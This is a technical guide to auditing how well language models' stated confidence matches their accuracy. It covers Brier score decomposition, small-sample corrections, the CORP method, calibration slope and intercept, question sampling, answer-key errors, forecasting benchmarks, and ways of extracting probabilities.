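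In Stephenson and colleagues' example of 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperature, the three terms combined exceeded the true score by up to 25% when there were few groups. For the confidence that language models state in words, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a discrepancy of 0.003 to 0.006 with ten groups. That is small relative to a Brier score of 0.2 but large relative to a reliability of 0.01. Stephenson and colleagues add the extra terms to resolution, whereas Siegert's method puts them into reliability, so auditors who use different methods can publish different figures from the same answers.

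Grouping by exact stated value avoids the problem, and it is often possible because language models tend to state rounded numbers. In Michael and colleagues' age-at-death task, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Haiku 3 gave only rounded numbers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded just 18% of the time.

Grouping answers by their exact stated confidence fails when nearly every answer has a different value. Each group then contains one answer, so its share of right answers is 0 or 1. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that reliability then equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals the uncertainty term. Any system would therefore appear to discriminate perfectly.

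### Small samples inflate the reliability term

Even a perfectly calibrated system will show gaps by chance, and because reliability squares the gaps, they cannot cancel out. If the true rate of right answers in a group is qₖ, the observed share has a variance of qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ. Weighting this by nₖ/n gives qₖ(1 − qₖ)/n, and the sum over all groups is the expected excess of measured reliability over its true value. For Version A with only 100 questions, the excess is (0.16 + 0.25)/100, or about 0.004, so the audit would on average report a reliability of 0.014 when the true figure is 0.010.

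The excess grows with the number of groups. A perfectly calibrated system that used the ten values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 would have an average reliability of about 0.017 on 100 questions and look worse than Version A.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed a correction. The auditor estimates the excess from the data, leaving out groups with a single answer:

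c = (1/n) Σ ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ) · nₖ/(nₖ − 1)

The corrected reliability is the original minus c. The auditor also subtracts c from resolution, then adds ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1) to both resolution and the uncertainty term, so the total stays the same. With all 1,000 questions, the correction lowers Version A's reliability only slightly, from 0.0100 to 0.0096, but cuts Version B's by about half, from 0.0004 to 0.0002. Ferro and Fricker also showed that no way of splitting the score can be entirely free of bias.

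The correction reduces the average bias but does little to reduce the random error in a single audit. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated 100 samples of 250 forecasts with a true reliability of 0.034. The uncorrected estimates were too high by 0.003 on average, and the corrected ones were too low by 0.001. But both had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across samples, four times the bias that the correction was meant to remove. A corrected reliability can also be negative, which means the data show no miscalibration beyond what chance would produce.

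According to Siegert, a 2012 paper by Jochen Bröcker, another specialist in forecast verification, showed that the observed shares cause trouble when there are nearly as many groups as forecasts. Bröcker had already replaced the groups with a smooth curve in 2008. To decide how smooth to make it, he left out each forecast in turn, fitted the curve to the others, and chose the smoothness that gave the best Brier score on the forecasts left out. An auditor can use the same test to choose the number of groups.

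### Letting the data choose the groups

Small changes in grouping can greatly alter a reliability diagram. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 groups of equal width, and got three very different curves. Their method, CORP, removes the need for the analyst to choose the groups. It assumes that a higher stated probability never goes with a lower chance of being right.

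The procedure starts with the share of right answers at each stated value, ordered from the lowest value to the highest. Wherever a value has a lower share than the one before it, the procedure merges the two and uses their joint share. It repeats this until the shares never fall as the stated value rises. Suppose a system gets 6 of 10 answers right at 0.5, 4 of 10 at 0.6 and 15 of 20 at 0.8. The first two values merge into a group with 10 of 20 right, and the recalibrated probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75.

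CORP then computes its terms as differences between Brier scores, as Siegert does, so the terms add up exactly and are never negative. They equal Murphy's terms for Version A, because its shares already rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

In the Niamey results, the European centre's ensemble forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always stating the base rate, because its miscalibration term of 0.066 outweighed a respectable discrimination term of 0.044. A statistically corrected version of the same forecast reduced miscalibration to 0.018 and the Brier score to 0.232, but discrimination also fell, to 0.030. The Brier scores alone would not have revealed that loss of discrimination.

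CORP does not remove the small-sample problem. Its miscalibration term cannot be negative, so even a perfectly calibrated system will score above zero on average. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the diagonal that shows how far the curve would stray by chance if the system were calibrated. The band assumes independent answers, but answers to ten questions about one drug are not independent. Their free software for the R programming language draws both the curve and the band.

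The assumption that shares never fall can also hide a real fault. In The Weather Channel's forecasts for the southeastern United States, for example, rain was less frequent after a stated 60% than after a stated 50%. CORP would merge the two values and make that reversal harder to see, so an auditor should publish the raw share for each stated value next to the curve.

### Calibration intercept and slope

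The reliability term gives the size of the miscalibration but not its direction. Medical statisticians describe the direction with two numbers, which they calculate on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The *calibration intercept* is α in the model

logit P(y = 1) = α + logit(p)

and the *calibration slope* is β in a second, separate model:

logit P(y = 1) = α′ + β · logit(p)

The intercept, α, should be 0. It is negative if the stated probabilities are too high on average and positive if they are too low. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study of a dementia risk score, notes that α is zero exactly when the average stated probability equals the observed rate. This is not true of α′, the constant in the second model, so an auditor who runs only that model and reports α′ as the intercept will mislead readers.

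The slope should be 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. Version A has an intercept of −0.60 and a slope of 0.77. Version B has an intercept of −0.09 but no slope, because it states only one value and fitting a slope requires at least two.

The intercept and slope can point to different faults. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a heart disease model with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, so its predicted risks were too high and too extreme. In the 2024 guidance, an ovarian cancer model had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93. Its predicted risks had roughly the right spread but were much too low overall.

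A system can also overstate its average chance of being right while its stated probabilities are too close together. Suppose it states 0.85 on 500 questions and gets 90% right, then states 0.65 on another 500 and gets 40% right. Its average stated probability is 0.75 and its accuracy is 0.65, so it is overconfident by ten points on average, with an intercept of −0.51. But its slope is 2.33, because it is underconfident by 5 points on the first group and overconfident by 25 on the second. If the provider lowered every stated probability by ten points to correct the average, the error on the first group would grow from 5 points to 15.

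Neither number can replace the reliability diagram, because an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a curve close to the diagonal, as Van Calster and colleagues warned in 2019. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) found that 30 of 40 recent papers interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration. Yet a system that doubled the correct odds on every answer would still have a slope of exactly 1. Language models also sometimes state 100%, for which the log-odds are infinite. The auditor has to report those answers separately or cap the stated confidence at a value such as 99.5%, and should choose the rule beforehand.

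### Reading a change between versions

The table below applies when both versions answered the same questions and the changes are larger than chance would produce. "Steady" means no change larger than that. The table omits resolution because higher accuracy alone can lower it. The causes listed are the most likely ones, and an auditor who sees only the outputs may not be able to confirm them.

| Accuracy | Reliability term | AUROC | Further sign | Likely cause |
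|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady | Steady | Brier score falls and average stated probability rises | The model answers better, and its confidence has kept pace. |
| Down | Up | Steady | Intercept falls and average stated probability is steady | The model answers worse, and its confidence has not followed. |
| Steady | Up | Steady | Intercept falls below 0 and slope is steady | The model states higher probabilities for all answers, perhaps after a change to its instructions. |
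| Steady | Up | Steady | Slope falls below 1 | The stated probabilities have become too extreme. |
| Steady | Down | Steady | The answers rank in the same order as before | The provider has recalibrated the numbers, for example by Platt scaling. |
| Steady | Down | Down, towards 0.5 | Most stated probabilities are close to the average accuracy | The numbers have collapsed towards a single value, as in Version B. |
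| Steady | Steady | Up | Resolution rises | The model has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. |

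## Choosing the questions and establishing the right answers

Since calibration depends on the population of questions, an auditor first has to settle the *sampling frame*, the list or procedure from which the questions come, and a source of truth for each question. Even customers with the same task can need different frames. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, gives the example of two companies that define spam in the same way but receive very different email. Jev, a classification model that its vendor TypeSafe sells with calibrated probabilities, returns the same probability to both for the same message and prompt, so it may be calibrated for only one of them. (Outside tests of Jev come in a later section.)

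### Four sources of questions

| Questions | Source of truth | Delay | Cost | Risk that the model was trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real usage | Experts grade the answers, or a later record settles them | Days to months | High, because the questions are varied and often vague | Low for recent questions, though the provider may train later versions on them |
| Written by experts | A reference work, or agreement between experts | Weeks | High, because experts write and check every question | Very low until the first use, then higher, because the provider has received them |
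| Public benchmarks | A published answer key | None | Almost nothing | High |
| Future events | The event, as a public body or a market records it | Days to months | Low | None, if the outcome is still open when the system answers |

Only questions taken from real usage are sure to resemble what customers ask. Collecting them requires access to usage logs, which a later section covers, and many have no single right answer. An auditor who drops those questions changes the population being audited and should report how many were dropped. Experts can write questions with clear answers, but their questions tend to be tidier and harder than those customers ask.

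Public benchmarks are inexpensive to use but often misleading. Michael and colleagues note that the models they tested had probably seen the answers to some question sets, such as the science trivia, in training. A model that has memorised answers scores higher than it would on new questions of the same difficulty. If its stated confidence does not rise as much as its accuracy, it will look underconfident on the benchmark and may still be overconfident in use.

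Most of the money in any of these designs goes to people rather than to querying the models. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models 300 questions each, at a cost of between $0.36 and $30.32 per model.

### Pooling different domains

Suppose a system states 80% confidence on every question in two domains of equal size, and gets 90% right in one and 70% in the other. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero and its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Within each domain, however, its ECE is 0.1. If a share w of the questions comes from the easier domain instead of half, overall accuracy is 0.7 + 0.2w. With a tolerance of 0.05 for ECE, the system passes whenever w is between 0.25 and 0.75, although it would fail in either domain alone.

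An audit of product recommendations shows how large the hidden errors can be. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) gave four language models the 30 most recent items in a user's history and asked each model for ten more, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. The audit compared these confidences with whether the recommended titles existed in the catalogue, since language models often invent products. Each combination of model and catalogue covered about 300 users and 3,000 recommendations.

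| Catalogue | Entries | Recommended titles that existed | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 62,423 | 97.3–99.4% | All four models underconfident |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 150,346 | 61.3–88.4% | Three underconfident, one overconfident |
| Amazon (toys and games) | 890,874 | 39.0–50.7% | All four overconfident |

Average stated confidence stayed between 67% and 86% in all twelve combinations and differed more between models than between catalogues. Each model kept roughly its own level while accuracy moved by 60 points, so the catalogue largely determined whether a model was over- or underconfident. With the three catalogues weighted equally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated about 73% and was right 78% of the time, while Mistral Large stated about 85% and was right 79% of the time. Although these average gaps are modest, both models were overconfident by at least 24 points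 on toys.

A single catalogue can also be too broad a domain. Ravikumar split the Amazon users by the popularity of an item held back from their history. Of the titles Mistral gave, 52.1% were real for users whose held-back item was popular and 28.2% for the rest, but its stated confidence hardly differed between the two groups.

Ravikumar thinks the models took the request for a confidence as a question about how good the recommendation was, rather than whether the title existed. A prompt that mentioned the catalogue lowered Claude's average confidence on Yelp from 67.2% to 53.0% and raised Llama's from 75.4% to 85.6%. Some of the error the audit measured may therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

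Human forecasts show the same pattern. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched the outcomes but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

The domain of the questions can also affect a model's score more than its version does. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, the Brier score of Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0.129 on weather questions to 0.229 on geopolitical ones, while the largest difference between two Claude models on the same questions was 0.009. The comparison is rough because the geopolitics score is based on only 34 questions and Brier scores partly reflect base rates.

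### When the base rate changes

A stated probability can become wrong when the mix of cases changes, even if the subject and the system stay the same. Suppose a spam filter states a 0.9 probability of spam for 18% of all spam and 2% of all legitimate messages. One company receives 500 of each. The filter gives 0.9 to 90 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, so it is calibrated at that value. Another company receives 100 spam messages and 900 legitimate ones. The filter gives 0.9 to 18 of each, so the correct probability there is 0.5.

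In general, if the share of positive cases changes from π₁ to π₂ and nothing else changes, the correct odds are

new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

For the spam filter, the old odds are 9 and the correction is 1/9, which gives odds of 1, or a probability of 0.5.

The condition that nothing else changes is strong. If the second company's spam is also better disguised, a smaller share of it will get a score of 0.9, and the correct probability will be below 0.5. Detecting this requires labelled messages from that company, because unlabelled data cannot establish calibration. Molas suggests that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough to recalibrate the scores by Platt scaling.

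The source of the questions can cause a shift of this size. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses two sets of yes-or-no questions about events after the start of March 2026. One set came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and 22% of those questions resolved as yes. Software wrote the other set, and 63% of those resolved as yes. If the sets differed only in this base rate, a 0.9 probability of yes that was correct for the software-written questions should be about 0.6 for the Polymarket ones.

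### Hard and easy questions

People tend to be most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard–easy effect*. Michael and colleagues found it in language models too. The models were overconfident on logic problems, which were hard for them (they averaged 58.6%), and underconfident on science and reading questions, which were easy.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, the age-at-death task, to vary difficulty alone, because logic problems and science trivia also differ in other ways. Each of its 808 questions gives a person's sex, an age the person has already reached, and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years for the guess. Life tables give the true chance that any guess is right, so the researchers could compare stated confidence with that chance without records of individual deaths.

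The models were heavily overconfident at the one-year margin but underconfident at 20 years, where they stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. Michael and colleagues then measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. They defined difficulty as one minus the best possible guess's chance of success. A slope of 0 means stated confidence falls as fast as difficulty rises, and a slope near 1 means it barely changes. The slope was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and almost exactly 1 for Claude Haiku 3. Models marketed as reasoning models averaged 0.17, and the others averaged 0.73.

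The models were from 2024 and 2025, and some may have had the life tables in their training data. In the other tests, the analysis included only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. That cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86, and the excluded questions may have been harder or easier than those kept.

An auditor who wants to report results by difficulty has to define difficulty without using the audited system's answers. If "hard" meant "the system got it wrong", every system would look overconfident on hard questions, even a perfectly calibrated one. For the medicines assistant, a sound measure of a question's difficulty would be the share of pharmacists who answer it correctly.

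### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose that the grader reverses a share e of the right-or-wrong labels at random. A group of answers with a true accuracy of q will then appear to have an accuracy of

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

If 5% of labels are reversed, a group of answers that is right 99% of the time appears to be right 94.1% of the time. A well-calibrated stated probability of 0.99 therefore looks overconfident by almost five points, which would use up nearly all the tolerance in the medicines specification. A true 0.8 appears as 0.77, and a true 0.5 does not change. Label errors do the most harm at the extremes, where users are most likely to act without checking.

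If a system's true accuracy were 99%, about five in six of its apparent errors would be mistakes in the answer key. It is therefore worth having a second expert regrade confident answers that the first grader marked wrong. Regrading only those would favour the provider, so the expert should also regrade a random sample of the answers marked right.

If the error rate is known, the auditor can reverse the formula:

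q = (observed share − e)/(1 − 2e)

Graders usually make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Ravikumar needed to decide whether a recommended title was in a catalogue, but the same title can be written in different ways. MovieLens, for example, lists the film "Se7en" as "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)". On identical recommendations, the share of toys counted as invented differed more than tenfold depending on the matching program. The most common rule accepts any title that contains all the words of a shorter catalogue entry. It accepted 27 of the 41 toys that a human annotator had judged to be missing from the catalogue.

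Ravikumar compared six methods with 201 human judgments and chose between them by *net bias*, the share of titles that the method accepts minus the share that the annotator accepts. The common rule had a net bias of +14 percentage points. Ravikumar adopted a language model that picked from eight candidate entries and had a net bias of −4 points.

A grader used to audit calibration needs a small net bias, but that is not enough. The adopted judge wrongly accepted 8 answers and wrongly rejected 16, so its errors partly cancelled in the total, but they may not cancel among answers with the same stated probability. The judge was also wrong on 2.3% of the films and 21.8% of the toys. An auditor should therefore check the grader separately in each domain and at high and low stated probabilities.

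Correcting results for a judge's two error rates takes more labels than one might expect. Ravikumar tried this, but the MovieLens sample contained only three titles that the annotator had judged to be missing, and three of the four corrected rates of invented films came out below zero.

The human check can also go wrong. In an early round, the annotator saw only the candidate entries that the matching program under test had found. Nobody could notice entries the program had missed, so the program appeared to miss nothing. Ravikumar discarded those labels.

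### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

Live forecasting benchmarks come closest to the routine of the weather services. Their operators ask many models the same questions about unresolved events, store the probabilities, and score them when the outcomes are known. The prediction-market price at the time of the forecast can serve as the baseline, much as the historical frequency of rain does for rain forecasts, because it roughly indicates how predictable the event was.

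The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of these benchmarks, ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from databases, such as those of economic statistics. It collects questions and outcomes every night and draws new rounds on a rolling basis. Another, Prophet Arena, adds 20 events a day, and its published results use events from Kalshi, a US prediction market.

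Models can be well calibrated on such questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored 23 models in Prophet Arena on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had expected calibration errors of 0.041 to 0.043, compared with 0.069 for the market prices. But the models received the current prices and a summary of the news, and 76% of the events were sports events.

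The newest figures come from FABench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Its first release has 287 questions in nine domains, all asked as of 1 July 2026. When the models could search, GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, although the two were almost equally accurate. With only 287 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly over ten groups would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, while Claude Opus 5.5 was probably miscalibrated to some degree. Search lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models that could use it, so an audit has to state whether search was on.

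FABench is a *backtest*, meaning that the models forecast events that had already happened. This removes the wait for outcomes, but the models might find them. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on backtest-based claims that models have matched top human forecasters, partly because many of the researchers admit to leaks. Wang and colleagues had another model review web pages and withhold any that contained later information, which it did in 16% of about 300,000 reviews. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found only 14 leaks that the routine one had missed. But some of the questions were written with the outcomes visible, and several providers do not state when their models' training data ends.

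An earlier set of results shows how a live question can fail when it is unclear which event the stated confidence refers to. Nel reported that GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.395 on 300 Kalshi questions. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer, and then for the confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 stated 50% or more on 299 of the questions, yet it was right 65.3% of the time when only 40% of the outcomes were yes. It must often have answered "no" and stated its confidence in that "no". The scoring treated these numbers as chances of "yes", which would make a confident and correct "no" look like a serious error. The reported ECE is therefore probably much too high. Nel also counted wrong answers directly, and found that the five models were wrong on 15% to 32% of the answers for which they stated more than 90% confidence.

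Comparisons with people are more recent but mostly concern accuracy, and neither of the two described here establishes calibration. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people with outstanding forecasting records, and finds that many entries' confidence intervals overlap with those forecasters'. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain.

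An AI system that copies a well-calibrated market price will be just as well calibrated but will add no information of its own. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 ForecastBench entrants scored worse than the price they were given, and that none beat it after a correction for the number of entrants. An auditor should either withhold market prices, as Wang and colleagues did by blocking prediction-market sites, or report the price's score next to the system's.

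### What forecasting questions leave out

A system that forecasts elections well may still be overconfident about drug doses. Forecasting questions cover public events with clear outcomes and omit most of what people use AI systems for, such as explaining a contract, finding a fault in a program or summarising a patient's notes. Forecasts are also about the chance of an event, whereas most confidence claims are about the chance that the system's own answer is right.

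Even within forecasting, the coverage is narrow. Nearly half of the FABench questions concern finance or the economy. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. One such kind is the conditional forecast, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because if the condition is not met, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

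The wait for answers narrows the choice of questions further. The median FABench question had 62 days left before it resolved, by which time a provider may have replaced the model. Some events resolve sooner. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models on 104 matches in five weeks, and none beat the betting market's Brier score. But an audit limited to events that resolve within a month will include many questions about sport and scheduled announcements.

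### A workable design

The auditor can combine these sources by dividing the questions into fixed domains, or *strata*, and sampling each separately. The plan below is for an imaginary general assistant.

| Domain | Source of truth | Fresh questions per round | Anchor questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine doses | Official product information | 1,000 | 200 | 30% |
| Personal tax | Tax authority's published rules | 1,000 | 200 | 25% |
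| Questions about a supplied document | Two readers, with a third for disagreements | 1,000 | 200 | 25% |
| Events within the next 30 days | Public record named in the question | 1,000 | None | 20% |

The auditor keeps the same domains from round to round and defines them by features of the question that are known before anyone sees an answer. A domain may need a further split between common and obscure subjects, as the toy catalogue showed.

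The auditor publishes the weights before the first question goes out. They should follow real usage if the auditor knows it, and otherwise reflect a stated judgment about what matters. Suppose the average stated probability is 8 points too high for medicines, 4 too low for tax, 2 too low for documents and 1 too high for events. The overall gap is then

0.30 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = +1.1 points

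Anyone who could choose the weights afterwards could bring this figure to zero. Even with fixed weights, the failure on medicines doesn't show in the overall figure, so a system should pass the audit only if it passes in every domain. Publishing the domain results also lets customers apply weights that match their own use.

ForecastBench shows why fresh questions alone are not enough for comparing versions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the benchmark compares new models with superforecasters who took part only in 2024. Because the two groups answered different questions, the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

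Anchor questions avoid that adjustment but need upkeep. The auditor rechecks their answers each round, because a maximum dose or a tax threshold can change, and drops any question whose answer has changed. To limit the damage from leaks, the auditor should also retire some anchors each round, perhaps a third, and replace them with unused questions from the same pool. If a new version of a system scores better than the last on the old anchors but not on the replacements or the fresh questions, the old anchors may have leaked into its training data.

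Events cannot serve as anchors because their outcomes become public. Instead, the old and new versions have to forecast the same open events on the same day, which is possible only while the provider still offers the old version. During that overlap, the auditor should also give both versions the fresh questions in the other domains, so that any difference between their results cannot come from a change in the questions.

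## Getting the stated probability out of a deployed model

The auditor needs a probability for each answer. A language model can supply one in several ways, and the resulting probabilities often disagree. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, put trivia questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 when they took confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, and 0.22 when the model put its confidence into words. An auditor who didn't specify the method could have reported either figure as the model's calibration.

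### Five forms of confidence

| Form | How the auditor gets it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A number in the text, such as "85%" | Reads it in the product's output, or asks for it in the prompt | The user, as a claim about the answer |
| A phrase such as "almost certainly" | Reads it in the answer | The user, as a claim with no agreed value |
| The probability of the answer token | Requests it through the provider's programming interface, if the provider offers it | Developers at most |
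| Agreement among repeated samples | Asks the same question many times and counts how often the answer recurs | Nobody, unless a product calculates and displays it |
| A probability for each option | Reads it in the output of a model built to return it, such as Jev | The customer, as a claim about every option |

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and give every possible next token a probability. For an answer of several tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. The result depends on the answer's wording as well as the model's confidence in it. For example, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one country may still divide it between "Britain" and "UK".

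OpenAI's *Using logprobs* presents token probabilities as a way for developers to assess a model's confidence. These probabilities are internal to the model, and become a claim only if a product displays them or a provider advertises them as calibrated. Agreement among samples is also internal, and it is perfect even when the model makes the same mistake every time.

An audit has to test the form of probability that the provider makes its claim about, and the report has to name that form. Good token probabilities don't make up for wrong percentages in the product's display, but they can help explain the failure. If the token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones and the displayed numbers do not, the provider has a better signal that it isn't using.

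### Phrases have no fixed value

An auditor can score a phrase such as "very likely" only after assigning it a probability. That probability could come from what people usually mean by the phrase or from how the model uses it. The second option works only if the model uses the phrase consistently.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. They told each model to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence. For every sentence, they sampled more responses to the same question and had another model judge which responses contradicted the sentence. They used the share that did not as their estimate of the model's confidence in the sentence. To get a value for each phrase, they averaged these estimates over all the sentences containing it.

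Values estimated on one part of a dataset predicted confidence on the rest with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The ranking of the phrases appeared more stable, with an average correlation between datasets of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, but this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it held steady for Qwen3-1.7B.

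Liu and Cohan's results make it doubtful that one table for converting phrases into numbers would work in every domain. They do not show how often a "probably" answer is right, because Liu and Cohan measured agreement rather than correctness. An auditor who has to test phrases can report the share of right answers for each phrase in each domain. To call a phrase overconfident, the auditor also needs a numerical meaning for it, ideally one the provider has published.

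### The same answer after a different prompt

The probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before them. Kim and Kang (2026) isolated this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They asked five open models questions from four datasets, with 734 to 1,155 questions for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model gave a short answer and the probability that the answer was correct. Kim and Kang then kept every answer, stated probability and grade fixed, and computed each answer's token probability after different prompts. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

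| Token probability of the same answers | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| Direction of error | Underconfident in 18 of 20 | Overconfident in all 20 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 |

The average ECE hardly changed, even though underconfidence had turned into overconfidence. The stated probabilities, which stayed the same throughout, had an AUROC of 0.702, so they discriminated better than the token probabilities after the bare question and worse than those after the original prompt.

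Changing the prompt affected individual combinations much more than the average. The difference in ECE between stated and token probabilities had a typical size of 0.304, and changing the prompt shifted it by 0.287. For AUROC, the difference was 0.145 and the shift was 0.189. On each measure, changing the prompt reversed which form of confidence was better in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only clear results in both directions.

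Most of the shift came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess, which changed the difference in ECE by 0.175. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the question to the start of the reply changed it by 0.031, and using another formula for ECE changed it by at most 0.027. The effect also appeared in four larger models, but it was small for four of the five original models on multiple-choice questions. Kim and Kang did not test closed commercial models. An auditor who needs token probabilities should read them after the prompt that the product uses.

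Stated probabilities also depend on wording. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked only for its probability, the models' stated probabilities were 11 points higher for the main spelling of a right answer than for another accepted spelling, but only about 6 points higher for a right answer than for another model's wrong one. An auditor who has several versions of a model rate a fixed list of statements therefore needs to keep the wording of each statement identical.

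### Web search and follow-up messages

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) measured how access to web search affects models' answers and stated confidence. The current figures come from tests in August 2026. Kale asked four models 783 questions about facts that were settled before the models' training data ended. Each model answered once without search and once with up to two searches, and stated a confidence between 0 and 1.

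| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Overconfidence cannot fully explain the four models' expected calibration error (ECE) with search, although Kale concludes that search made all four overconfident. No stated probability exceeds 1, so overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was wrong 15.4% of the time with search, so at least 0.11 of its ECE of 0.27 must come from answers with too low a stated probability. The other three models' ECEs with search also exceed their shares of wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a reported Brier score of 0.41 with search, which is worse than the 0.13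 it would have scored by stating 1.0 for every answer. The models may have stated low probabilities for some answers that they had looked up correctly, or the scoring may be faulty.

The change is still large enough to be a reason to test a product with search on if its customers have it on. Its direction may differ by task, since search mostly lowered ECE on the FABench forecasting questions.

Kale also asked two of the models for their confidence on 100 questions, using two wordings, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the numbers. A high correlation does not rule out an effect of wording on calibration. A wording that added ten points to every number would leave the correlation at 1 but could make a calibrated system overconfident.

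Conversations raise a similar problem. After each first answer, Zhang and colleagues sent the model a message meant to persuade it to change that answer. On the trivia questions, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.06 to 0.26 for token probabilities and from 0.22 to 0.42 for stated confidence. Llama also changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Gemma 2 9B was less affected. The ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.31, and on one other dataset its ECE fell slightly.

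The messages were meant to mislead, so ordinary follow-up questions may do less damage. An auditor should start a new conversation for every question, because earlier exchanges could affect later answers. The verdict then covers only first answers. If customers typically have long conversations with the product, the auditor can test second answers as a separate domain.

### Scoring a hidden probability with one call

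Many interfaces do not reveal token probabilities. A method from September 2026 can score them anyway, with a single call per question. In Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, the model judges whether a statement is true by answering A or B. Internally, it gives each of these tokens a score, z. The probability of A, leaving all other tokens aside, is

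p = 1/(1 + e^−(z_A − z_B))

which means that z_A − z_B = ln(p/(1 − p)). Under *greedy decoding*, the model always outputs the token with the higher score, so an ordinary answer reveals only whether p is above 0.5. But some providers let callers add a constant, or *bias*, to the score of a chosen token. If the auditor adds

b = −ln(t/(1 − t))

to the score of A, the model outputs A exactly when p is at least t.

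Suppose A means "true" and the hidden p is 0.8, so A's score exceeds B's by ln 4, or 1.39. With t = 0.9, the bias is −2.20 and the difference becomes −0.81, so the model outputs B and the auditor learns that p is below 0.9. With t = 0.3, the bias is +0.85 and the model outputs A.

The auditor could find p by asking about the same statement again and again with different thresholds. Plaud and colleagues avoid those extra calls because the Brier score can be built from simpler *elementary losses*, one for each threshold:

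- If the statement is true and p is below t, the loss L_t is 1 − t.
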